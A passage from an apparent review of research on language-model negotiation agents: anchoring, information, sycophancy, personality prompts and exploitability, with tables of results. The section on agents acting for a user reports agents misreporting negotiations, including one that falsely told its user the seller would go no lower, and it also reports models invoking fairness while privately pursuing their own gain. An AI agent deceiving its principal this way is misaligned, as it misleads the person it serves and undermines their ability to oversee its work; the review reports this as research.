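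| Seller opens at $400, not $300 | Price stays at $247 | Price rises, for example from $250 to $275 |
| Delay becomes more costly | Opener's advantage grows | No change |
| Delay costs nothing | Opener's advantage disappears | The pull remains |

To detect anchoring, a researcher has to set the opening number and keep everything else the same. A correlation between opening and final terms isn't enough. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract games, the correlation between the first and final quantities was 0.911 when buyers opened. But the best quantity depended on demand, which only the buyer knew, so two perfectly rational agents would have produced a high correlation too.

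### Experiments that change the opening price

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a proper test. Its benchmark, AgoraBench, covers nine kinds of market. The researchers score buyers with a measure called MERIT, which they also use to coach agents. In the plainest market, the seller opened at $550 in one version and $520 in another, for the same camera. In a third version, the buyer named a price first. The table shows the average final prices.

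| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Lowering the opening price by $30 lowered the final price by $5 to $15. Oh and colleagues read this as anchoring, and they see a first-mover advantage in the last column. Rubinstein's theory can't explain that advantage, because delay carried no penalty in these games. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception and paid more when it opened. A buyer who opens can set a favorable anchor but can also start too high.

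The evidence is weak. Each average comes from at most ten negotiations and is given without a margin of error, and the buyers are old models. A buyer might also reasonably take a lower asking price as a sign of a lower cost, and that inference may explain some of the effect.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on 161 products from Craigslist, a site for second-hand goods. They told some seller agents to start above their target price, but not by how much. In a third condition, they also warned the buyer about the tactic. The table gives the seller's result on a scale where 0 is the lowest price the researchers counted as acceptable and 1 is the seller's target.

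| Model in both roles | No instruction | Seller opens high | Buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Instructing the seller to open high raised prices for all four models, and warning the buyer undid only a sixth to a half of the increase. Reasoning models (OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ) were less susceptible as buyers. But a seller that follows this instruction may also bargain harder afterward, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole tactic, not only the effect of the first offer on the buyer.

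### Going back on an earlier offer

Some agents don't stay close to their own opening offer. In one of Oh and colleagues' conversations, a GPT-4o-mini buyer with a budget of $500 offered $480 for the camera. When the seller came down from $550 to $515, the buyer lowered its offer to $475. When the seller came down to $500, the buyer lowered its offer again, to $450. The seller refused, the buyer returned to $480, and the seller accepted.

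Oh and colleagues call this unstable anchoring and say that people rarely bargain this way, since their offers usually move toward the other side's. The buyer may not have lost any money by lowering its offers, because the seller was coming down too. But after seven more messages, the buyer paid what it had first offered. The seller also made a mistake when it refused $450 because it thought this was below its cost, although it had started out willing to sell for anything above $400.

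### Knowing the other side's priorities

If agents follow opening offers because they lack better information, telling them what the other side wants should help. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026). A buyer and a seller, both running on Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, model, warranty, delivery date and trade-in value.

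Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered to it. The researchers drew new weights for every negotiation and scored each side's result from 0, its worst permitted contract, to 1, its ideal one. In some conditions, an agent also received a list of the other side's preferences, ranked as critical, important or flexible. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
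|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller a list of the buyer's preferences helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, at under twice its standard error, but the seller clearly didn't profit. A competent seller should have done at least as well as before, because it could have ignored the list and the buyer's prompt didn't mention it. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer again gained when only the seller had the list, this time by 0.070.

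The agents had noticed the information. Another language model read their private reasoning and checked which of the other side's five main priorities they had identified, and in which direction. Informed agents scored above about 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. This required little inference, since the answers were in their prompts, but even agents without a list did better than chance.

When an agent moved toward what it thought the other side wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own priorities in the same offer. Sellers gave way more often than buyers. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a higher price in return. The average price differed by less than $1,000 depending on which side had given way.

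The prompts may have encouraged this. They told both sides that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider reasonable offers. But they also told informed agents to use the other side's critical items as leverage and never to concede anything without getting something in return. The sellers followed the instructions about reaching a deal much better than the ones about leverage and concessions.

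### Why the first price lasted

In the 123 deals for a sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price either side proposed and only weakly on how much the buyer or seller cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents anchored on the opening price and adjusted it slightly.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the researchers didn't set the opening prices. Still, the opening price probably didn't reveal much about the agents' priorities. If it had, those priorities should also have predicted the final price fairly well, and they didn't. This makes anchoring more plausible here than in the supply contracts.

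The software may also explain why some opening prices survived. An agent only had to state the terms it wanted to change, and the program filled in the rest from the previous offer, so a price that nobody disputed stayed in the contract. With ten terms to discuss, and price accounting for only 17 percent of the buyer's score, neither agent may have gone back to it. A firm would get the same bad price under either explanation, but making agents review every term would help only if they had overlooked the price.

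### Stating what one wants in return

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the agents trade concessions. Before each offer, both agents had to name a term they could give up, a term they wanted in return, and a package combining the two.

The plans didn't help. Among informed agents, the buyer's average score fell from 0.725 to 0.696, the seller's rose from 0.440 to 0.463, and the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent. With 100 negotiations per condition, these changes could all be due to chance. The contracts came no closer to the efficient frontier, the set of contracts that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. Their average distance from it was 0.053 without the plans and 0.058 with them.

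Sensible plans can fail. In one example, a buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in exchange for a trade-in allowance of $7,000. The seller replied that it would include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense separately, but the seller's didn't answer the buyer's. The template called for one trade at a time, and neither agent built on the other's last proposal.

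The agents used what they knew to find contracts that were better for the pair, but not to get a larger share for themselves. Without plans, the average distance from the efficient frontier was 0.084 when neither side had a list and 0.053 when both did.

### A counterpart with known settings

When a language model does badly in bargaining with another, it is hard to tell whether it misread its counterpart, used good information badly, or faced a tough counterpart. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built TERMS-Bench to separate these causes. They replaced the counterpart with a program whose rules they knew exactly.

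The program has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. After its first offer, it sets each new price like this:

new price = last price − λ · (last price − reservation price) + noise

If a selling program last asked for $80 and will go no lower than $50, a λ of 0.2 lowers its price to $74, apart from the noise. Urgency and a conciliatory stance raise λ. Large concessions by the agent lower it, so the program then concedes less. GPT-5.2 writes the program's messages but doesn't affect its prices or decisions.

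Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the messages revealed. Two versions of the program can follow the same pricing rules and differ only in whether their tone reflects their true stance. If an agent does worse against the version with the informative tone, the messages must have misled it. Other versions react more strongly to the agent's recent offers, add more noise, or apply pressure.

Thirteen agents played the same 1,800 negotiations. The table shows seven of these agents and a simple rule that closes 30 percent of the distance to its reservation price with each offer. It covers only the negotiations in which a deal was possible, and failure to reach a deal counts as zero surplus. The belief error combines mistakes about the program's reservation price, urgency and stance.

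| Agent | Deals closed | Share of surplus | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 0.218 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% | 0.271 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60% | 0.212 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53% | 0.242 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0.251 |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 39% | – |

Every agent except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95 percent of the possible deals, so they would look about equal if you only counted deals. But their shares of the surplus ranged from 52 to 69 percent. Accurate beliefs didn't guarantee a good result. Grok 4.20 had the smallest belief error but got less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the largest.

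All 13 agents got a smaller share of the surplus when the program's tone was informative, by 1 to 6 percentage points. For nine of them, the difference was too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4.6, which got the most surplus overall, was one of the two agents that lost the most. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much, while messages that applied pressure made them bargain erratically.

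The agents also failed to learn during a negotiation. Over ten rounds, the leading models' belief errors stayed flat or grew, even though each new price gave them more evidence about the program.

### Odds and facts

Zhang and colleagues next gave some agents the information those agents had failed to work out. They first supplied the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the program's hidden settings after each round, then revealed the settings. They compared the results with those of a reference program that calculates the best move from its beliefs about the settings.

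The probabilities closed only 1 percent of the gap to the reference program for Claude Opus 4.7, and 18 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Revealing the settings closed another 53 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and another 82 percent for Grok 4.20, and took Claude Opus 4.7 past the reference program. Only GPT-4o-mini gained little from either kind of help.

So the stronger agents can use a plain fact, such as the lowest price the other side will accept, but they have more trouble choosing an offer when they know only the odds. In the car negotiations, by contrast, a list of facts didn't help the seller. An agent that knows the other side's lowest price knows how far to push, but a list of priorities is useful only to an agent that can plan a series of trades.

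TERMS-Bench is an imperfect model of real bargaining. The program's rules are simpler than a person's habits, and the benchmark's payoffs don't shrink with delay, so it tests whether agents notice urgency in others but not whether they are patient themselves. When Zhang and colleagues made the prices more realistic by basing the negotiations on products sold by Amazon, the ranking of 11 models stayed nearly the same (rank correlation 0.90). In this version, the agents could see a reference price for each product, and informative messages did less harm. Staying close to a reference price isn't necessarily anchoring, because the price is evidence of what the other side will accept.

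### Does fuller information help?

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied what each side knew, using a simpler game and newer models. A seller with a cost and a buyer with a value bargained over one price in at most two, four or six messages. With the least information, each side knew only its own cost or value. With coarse information, both also learned whether a profitable deal existed. With full information, both knew the cost and the value.

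Full information often made agreement more likely and the division less even. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement with a copy of itself 70 percent of the time under coarse information and 93 percent under full information. But its average score for evenness, calculated with GLEE's fairness formula, fell from 0.84 (equivalent to a 70-30 split) to 0.24 (about 94-6).

Whether this means that information hurts depends on the goal. Erdogan and colleagues' main bargaining score is this evenness score with failed negotiations counted as zero, so a very uneven deal scores almost as low as no deal. With six messages, full information raised this score for seven of the ten models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

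In terms of theory, the uneven deals are the better play. The last message can only accept or refuse, and it always belongs to the agent that moved second. The opener therefore makes the last possible offer at every message limit. Since delay costs nothing, an opener with full information should end up with nearly the whole surplus, whether the limit is two messages or six. These are the average shares that sellers got in self-play:

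| Model and condition | Seller opens | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, full information | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, two messages, coarse | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.1, two messages, full | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, six messages, full | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages, full | 98.7% | 17.4% |

With two messages, GPT-5.1 plays almost exactly as theory predicts. With six, Grok 4.7 still comes close, but GPT-5.1 moves toward an even split. Claude Opus 5.5 moves much further, and its evenness score under full information rises from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. The opener's bargaining power is the same in both games, but it is harder to see when more messages come before the last offer.

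GPT-5.1 sometimes began to use that power late in a negotiation. In 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations under full information, it made an offer in the fifth message, the last one that could contain an offer. In 13 of those 17, it asked for more than in its previous offer. This resembles the GPT-4o-mini buyer's retreat from $480, but it makes strategic sense here because the other side could no longer make a counteroffer.

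Information also did little to help an agent that couldn't make an offer. In two-message negotiations where the seller opened, the seller's gain was higher for all ten models when only the seller was told both numbers than when both sides got coarse information. When the buyer opened, the same change left the seller's gain the same or lower for nine of the ten.

Full information helped most clearly when the surplus was small and agents might otherwise miss the deal. In games between different models, it raised the main score for every pair when the surplus was 15 or less, but lowered it for every pair that included GPT-5.1 when the surplus was above 35.

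Full information also prevented Claude Sonnet 5 from trying to accept loss-making prices. Across 90 negotiations in each condition, it tried to do so eight times with the least information, five times with coarse information and never with full information. In 11 of these 13 cases, it wrote in its explanation that it should refuse. One buyer with a value of 41.4 calculated in its explanation that it would lose 13.6 at a price of 55 but still accepted, and the software blocked the deal.

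Each of these results is based on only 15 pairs of costs and values, and all the models ran with low reasoning effort. More reasoning might help them work out what the last offer is worth or avoid accepting a bad price.

### When it matters who opens

The agent that opened had a large advantage in these games, but in Liang and Xu's supply contracts the buyer's share was almost the same whichever side opened. The number of replies allowed may explain much of the difference. Liang and Xu's agents had up to ten rounds, and most models in Erdogan and colleagues' study divided the surplus more evenly when they could exchange more messages.

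A small opener effect limits how much anchoring there can be, but doesn't rule it out. If every opener made an ambitious demand and the final terms stayed close to it, buyers would do clearly better when they opened. But if some openers ask for a lot and others for very little, their effects can cancel out in the average even though each opening affects its own negotiation. In Liang and Xu's games, final payments stayed close to the opening proposals, though the researchers didn't choose those openings. To measure both the opener effect and anchoring, an experimenter would have to assign opening offers at random in a game where delay reduces the players' payoffs, and none of these studies did so.

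## Is a trained wish to please behind the concessions?

A trained wish to please may explain some of language model agents' concessions, but the study that proposes this cause doesn't test it. Several results fit other explanations better. For example, agents sometimes refuse good offers from people, and the same model can be demanding as a buyer but soft as a seller.

### Four possible causes

Developers train most chat models partly by having people compare answers and making the preferred kind more likely. Since people tend to like agreement, the model may learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the other party at the expense of accuracy or the task. In a negotiation, the easiest way to please the other party is to concede better terms.

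The concessions have at least three other possible explanations. A model may have learned from human text that equal shares are fair, or it may get the arithmetic wrong. It may also be imitating how people in its training text behave in the role its prompt assigns, such as a seller or a friendly helper.

Any of these could lead a seller to accept too little, but they predict different things elsewhere:

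| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Wish to please | The agent gives way past the halfway point, in either role, and seldom refuses an offer |
| Norm of equal shares | Terms stay near half, and the agent refuses very unequal offers even at a cost to itself |
| Errors of calculation | Mistakes go in both directions and are rarer in stronger models and simpler games |
| Role or persona | Terms change with the agent's role or description, even when the payoffs are the same |

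The predictions overlap somewhat. A model that had learned to please customers in particular, for instance, would be soft only as a seller.

### A cause proposed without a test

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, from August 2026, suggests that sycophancy is a cause of agents' early concessions and their preference for even splits. It cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy toward users in assistants from several model families and traced it partly to raters' preference for agreeable answers. The 2023 study did not test assistants bargaining with opponents.

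Two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, each negotiated against a copy of itself. The two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, a unit of A is worth 2 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, and the values are reversed for B. The best deal gives all of A to agent 1 and all of B to agent 2, for a total value of 400. Splitting each good evenly yields 300, or 75 percent of the maximum.

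In free conversation, with 30 negotiations per model, the deals achieved 75 percent of the maximum with Llama 3.1 and 76 percent with Scout. This looks like the work of agents that split everything down the middle. But suppose agent 1 gets a units of A and b units of B:

total value = (2a + b) + (100 − a) + 2·(100 − b) = 300 + a − b

The total is 300 whenever a equals b. Two agents therefore score 75 percent whether they split both goods evenly or one hands everything to the other. The score can't show whether an agent conceded too much, and the results don't include each agent's share or the sequence of its offers.

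When the agents had to use a formal message format, Scout's deals rose to about 83 percent of the maximum, while Llama 3.1's rose only slightly. Scout's training was the same in both conditions, so training alone doesn't determine how much value it misses. The format may have made good trades easier to see or left less room for agreeable talk.

The researchers call sycophancy a plausible hypothesis that their experiments don't directly test. To tell a sycophantic concession from a reasoning error, they suggest examining the models' internal workings or changing specific parts of the prompt.

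### Refusals and bad arithmetic

The Osaka experiment allows a rough test of whether a trained wish to please explains the concessions. GPT-5.4 sometimes refused a person's offer and then proposed terms that were worse for itself than the offer it had refused. An agent that mainly wanted to please would have accepted the offer, so a calculation error is a more likely cause of these concessions.

Calculation errors are also the simplest explanation for most of the loss-making supply contracts in Liang and Xu's study. In self-play, the three flagship models always followed the instruction never to accept a loss, but the three baseline models signed loss-making contracts in 19 percent of their negotiations. Nearly all of these contracts came from the two models that don't reason before they answer, GPT-4o-mini (36 percent of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20 percent). The third baseline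 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason, and its rate was 3 percent.

In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals that Liang and Xu classified, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from sales. In the other 29, the seller accepted less than its costs. A seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, while a buyer has to estimate how many units it will sell. Losses were more common for the party with the harder calculation, and there would be no reason to expect that difference if the agents conceded out of a wish to please.

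Liang and Xu caution that an agent may also have done the sum correctly but ignored the instruction. Something like this happened in Erdogan and colleagues' price game, where Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making prices after writing that it should refuse them. Simple errors can't explain the behavior of the flagship models, which avoided losses in self-play but responded much less to patience than the equilibrium predicts. They could still be failing at the harder calculation of how far patience should move the price.

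The best evidence for a wish to please comes from agents that give up more than an equal split would require. In Qian and colleagues' chip game, for example, models proposed lopsided trades. If they had simply copied people's sense of fairness, they would have proposed more even ones. But the models may have misjudged what the chips were worth.

*LLM Rationalis?* reports a house sale in which GPT-4o-mini yielded as a seller but not as a buyer. This is some evidence against a general habit of yielding, and the model may have learned something specific to selling.

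### Different leanings from different makers

If training on human approval had the same effect on every model, models from different companies should lean in the same direction. In Liang and Xu's games, they don't. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus when each model bargained with itself:

| Maker | Flagship | Mid-range | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% | 40% |
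| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% | 50% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% | 70% |

Liang and Xu conclude that training on human feedback does not make all models favor the buyer, since OpenAI's models lean toward the seller.

This evidence is limited because self-play puts the same model on both sides. If a model is very accommodating in both roles, its buyer and seller both give way, the two effects cancel, and the surplus ends up near an even split. Two stubborn agents could produce the same result. Google's 50 percent therefore shows only that its models were about equally soft, or equally tough, in the two roles. The table is evidence against a shared tendency to favor one side, but it doesn't rule out a shared wish to please the other party.

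Games against a common opponent are more informative. Against Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max got 61 percent of the surplus as a buyer, and GPT-5.2 got 43 percent. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept only 21 percent, compared with 46 percent for GPT-5.2. A general wish to please can't explain why Qwen3-Max was both tougher than GPT-5.2 as a buyer and much softer as a seller.

Qwen3-Max may have conceded as a seller simply because it set prices by adding a small margin to its cost. Liang and Xu report that it tended to answer offers with a price slightly above cost. In a high-demand contract for 80 units, a seller with a cost of $30 per unit who adds 10 percent earns $240 out of a surplus of about $2,160, or 11 percent. Qwen3-Max sellers kept a similar share, 9 percent, in self-play. Adding a margin to cost is a common way to set prices, and the model could have learned this from business writing without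 any wish to please the buyer. GPT-5.2 reasoned more about fair splits and covering its costs, while Gemini 3 Pro discussed the two sides' patience and opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent of the surplus.

The differences between makers persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, so friendly or forceful language can't be the whole cause. But language does matter for some models. Without messages, the buyer's share in GPT-5-mini's games rose from 42 to 51 percent, and the other OpenAI model below the flagship also shifted toward the buyer. Google's two stronger models shifted toward the seller, and the remaining five models showed no detectable change. Even without messages, an agent could still be sycophantic by accepting a number to please its opponent.

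The makers also stayed in the same order when Liang and Xu removed discounting, so the leanings don't depend on how each model handles a discount factor.

Even talk of fairness varied with the model's maker and role. Models sometimes appealed to fairness while privately planning for their own gain. Google's models did this about 9 percentage points less often as buyers than as sellers, while Alibaba's did it about 9 points more often as buyers. A norm that every model had absorbed from the same kind of text wouldn't obviously produce opposite patterns.

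The averages are only a rough guide to each company's style because they cover just three models per company. Alibaba's smallest model, at 53 percent, was closer to Google's flagship than to Alibaba's own. The companies also differ in their training text, safety training and instructions to raters. Liang and Xu point out that to isolate the cause, researchers would need to train the same base model in different ways and compare how the versions bargain.

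### Which party is the agent pleasing?

A chat model learns to please its user, but a bargaining agent works for one party and talks mostly to another. In the sample code from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, each agent receives its opponent's messages in the slot where a user's messages normally go. If a model has learned to satisfy whoever writes in that slot, it might treat its opponent as the person to help.

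If agents concede because they were trained to please, bringing the real user into the conversation could change how they bargain. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with eight models and seven games, including price haggling and the division of $100. Both sides used the same model. In half of the 11,200 runs, each agent's prompt stated what its principal wanted. In the other half, one agent had to ask a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, what they wanted and get their approval for the final deal.

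Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average than agents without one. They conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. They were also more likely to present a flexible wish as a fixed limit, doing so in 17 percent of runs compared with 3 percent. One user called a price "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable.

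The gain was largest in two games where whatever one side wins, the other loses, at 36 percent for selling a single good and 26 percent for dividing $100. There was no significant gain in the two games about dividing several kinds of items, which rewarded finding good trades. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7 percent on average, which could be due to chance.

These results would make sense if the agents had switched from pleasing the opponent to pleasing the user. To find out whether the user's presence was enough, Pan and colleagues added two kinds of user who took less part:

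| What the user does | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct toward the user |
|---|---|---|
| Always leaves it to the agent | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Gives instructions at the start, then leaves it to the agent | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

Having a user to please didn't raise the agents' payout when that user stayed silent. The agents seem to have earned more because of what users told them, and perhaps because users could turn down a poor deal.

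The misconduct in the last column, mostly misreporting of the negotiation, fits a wish to please the user even less well. In one case, an agent pushed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would go no lower, although the seller had never said so. That agent seems to have been more concerned with closing the deal than with pleasing its user. Another model read the transcripts and judged that rates ranged from 50 percent of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 to under 2 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra. Misconduct toward the other side also roughly doubled, from 2.6 to 5.5 percent. It had essentially no relation to the agent's payout.

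Pan and colleagues do not establish why the agents make concessions. They also used simulated users, and real people might give vaguer instructions or put more pressure on an agent.

### Agents told to be agreeable

Researchers can also make an agent accommodating on purpose by giving it a personality. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) had a buyer demand a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review taken down. The buyer's prompt described it as high or low on one of five standard personality traits. An agreeable buyer, for example, was described as "kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting, empathetic".

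Every buyer began by asking for a full refund. By the last turns, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40 percent of it, while disagreeable buyers had given up less than 10 percent for most of the conversation. The agreeable buyers reached a deal in 20 percent of negotiations and the disagreeable ones in none. All the reported rates are multiples of 10, which suggests that each personality was tested in only about ten negotiations, so the difference in deals could easily be due to chance.

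In a separate study of three models, agreeableness was the main trait that increased cooperation, and the other traits mattered little, according to *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026).

These experiments show that a few words in a prompt can produce large concessions. They provide less evidence about why an agent concedes without such words, because telling a model to be cooperative and trusting comes close to telling it to concede. Han and colleagues also gave every buyer a personality, so there is no buyer without one to compare with the other two. The results do show that a model can bargain in ways other than its usual one.

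*LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (Noh and Chang, 2024) used an older model, GPT-4-turbo, but measured payoffs as well as concessions. Agents with ten different personalities played each other in 1,000 games to divide $100 and 500 games to divide three kinds of food. In the food games, the player that opened valued crepes most and apples least, and the other player had the opposite preferences. Players had six rounds and got nothing if they made no deal.

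Payoffs lost no value over time, and the second player made the last offer, so in theory that player should keep $99 of the $100, or everything except one crepe in the food games.

In many of the food games, the first player did slightly better than the second. Of the 130 food games that reached the last round, 64 ended with a refusal that left both sides with nothing. Neither a wish to please nor self-interest explains why an agent would choose nothing over something. A norm of fairness might explain it. So might spite, especially since some of the agents had hostile personalities.

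### When giving way pays

An accommodating agent doesn't always do worse. In Noh and Chang's games, the more agreeable agents earned the most overall because they reached the most deals. But they got worse terms when they split the $100 with a disagreeable agent, which averaged $67 if it moved first and $59 if it moved second. In the food games, the two types did about equally well, because both could gain by trading away what they valued least.

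The largest body of evidence on this comes from MIT's negotiation competition. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) covers 180,098 negotiations (later counts are slightly higher) between agents whose instructions came from 278 people. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Each agent met every other agent twice in each kind of negotiation.

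The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side, and for dominance, meaning firmness and pursuit of one's own interests. An agent could score high on both. They then estimated how each quality was related to the results, holding the other constant:

outcome = β0 + β1 · warmth + β2 · dominance + error

Warmer agents reached more deals. The other results depend on whether one counts the negotiations that failed:

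| Quality and outcome | All negotiations | Only those with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth: total value created in the two contracts | More | No clear difference |
| Warmth: agent's own points in the two contracts | More | Fewer |
| Dominance: agent's own points in the two contracts | No clear difference | More |
| Dominance: value claimed in the price negotiation | More | More |

Warm agents created more value mainly because they reached agreement more often. Their deals were no better for the two sides combined, and the warm agent got less out of them. It could still earn more overall. For example, a warm agent that closes 90 of 100 negotiations at 48 points each earns 4,320 points, while a cold agent that closes 75 at 55 points each earns 4,125.

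An agent can be warm in this sense without giving way. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "Therapist 2.0", whose instructions put building rapport above everything else but also told it to use what it learned from listening to get as much value as it could. It did well at reaching deals, at securing its own share and at leaving a good impression. An entry with openly ruthless instructions often failed to reach a deal.

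The competition doesn't prove that adding warm words to a prompt improves results. People wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote warmer instructions may also have written better ones in other ways, which the regression doesn't account for because it includes only warmth and dominance. The ratings also describe the instructions, which the agents didn't always follow.

How much an agent can gain by being agreeable depends on how often talks would otherwise fail. In Noh and Chang's games over $100, more than a third of negotiations ended without a deal, so a more agreeable agent had a lot to gain. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, 98.9 percent of self-play negotiations ended in agreement. Being more agreeable could add at most about 1 percent more deals, so an agent that gave up more than about 1 percent of its profit on each deal to get them would earn less overall.

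A concession can be worthwhile if it saves time. If it brings agreement one round sooner, a seller with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 can give up a tenth of its profit and break even, while a seller with a δ of 0.4 can give up 60 percent. Conceding early may therefore serve an impatient principal well. It looks more like a habit of pleasing if the agent concedes just as quickly when its principal loses almost nothing by waiting.

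### When opponents can choose their style too

In a competition, an agent's score depends on who else enters. A soft style may do well among other soft agents but badly once principals start sending tough ones. To find out which styles would last, researchers have to work out which agent each principal would pick, given the others' picks.

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, treat this choice as a game, which they call a meta-game. Their agents negotiate over a set of items that each side values differently. Each language model counts as one strategy, and the researchers estimate from the negotiations what each model earns against the others. They look for equilibria, in which no principal could do better by switching to another model.

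A made-up example shows how this differs from a ranking. Suppose principals can choose between a soft agent and a tough one, with these average payoffs:

| Own agent | Against a soft agent | Against a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 45 | 30 |
| Tough | 55 | 10 |

A tough agent earns 55 instead of 45 if everyone else sends a soft one, so some principals will switch to tough agents. If everyone else sends a tough agent, most talks fail, and a soft one earns 30 instead of 10. When a third of the agents are tough, both styles earn 40 on average, so both survive, although everyone would have earned 45 if all the agents had been soft.

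Smithline and colleagues judge the agents by how they do in such an equilibrium, using three measures. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best available choice. Both styles have zero regret in this example, because a principal gains nothing by replacing a soft agent with a tough one when the population is already one-third tough, even if the soft agent loses every time the two meet. Welfare measures how well the two sides do together, so the harm done by tough agents would show up there. Envy-freeness measures whether either side would rather have the other's items. A model can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

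## Who takes advantage of these agents, and how much do they lose?

Agents running on stronger models usually get better terms from agents running on weaker ones. The weaker side loses from about 1 percent to more than 10 percent of the price. An agent can lose far more, up to its whole stock, to people who set out to trick it.

### What exploitability means

An agent's exploitability is how much it loses to a counterpart that takes advantage of its habits. In game theory, the exact measure compares what a player gets in equilibrium with what it gets against an opponent who knows its habits and makes the best possible use of them:

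exploitability = equilibrium payoff − payoff against the best-informed opponent

A mistake doesn't always make an agent exploitable. GPT-5.4 lost points in the Osaka experiment by refusing low offers, but a well-informed opponent would have avoided making them.

This measure is hard to apply to negotiations in ordinary language because nobody can list everything the opponent might say. Researchers therefore use simpler tests, such as pitting an agent against a stronger model or comparing its results in the same negotiation with and without a hostile tactic from the other side. They also count the deals in which an agent accepts terms worse than its own reservation price. All of these methods can miss weaknesses, since a stronger model won't necessarily exploit them and testers try only a few tactics.

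### Strong models against weak ones

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronic devices, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had a budget and made the first offer, and the two sides could negotiate for up to 30 rounds. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, across 50 products and five budgets.

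The researchers measured how much a principal loses by using a weak agent, comparing 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models as the weak ones.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Average price, compared with R1 on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
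| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |

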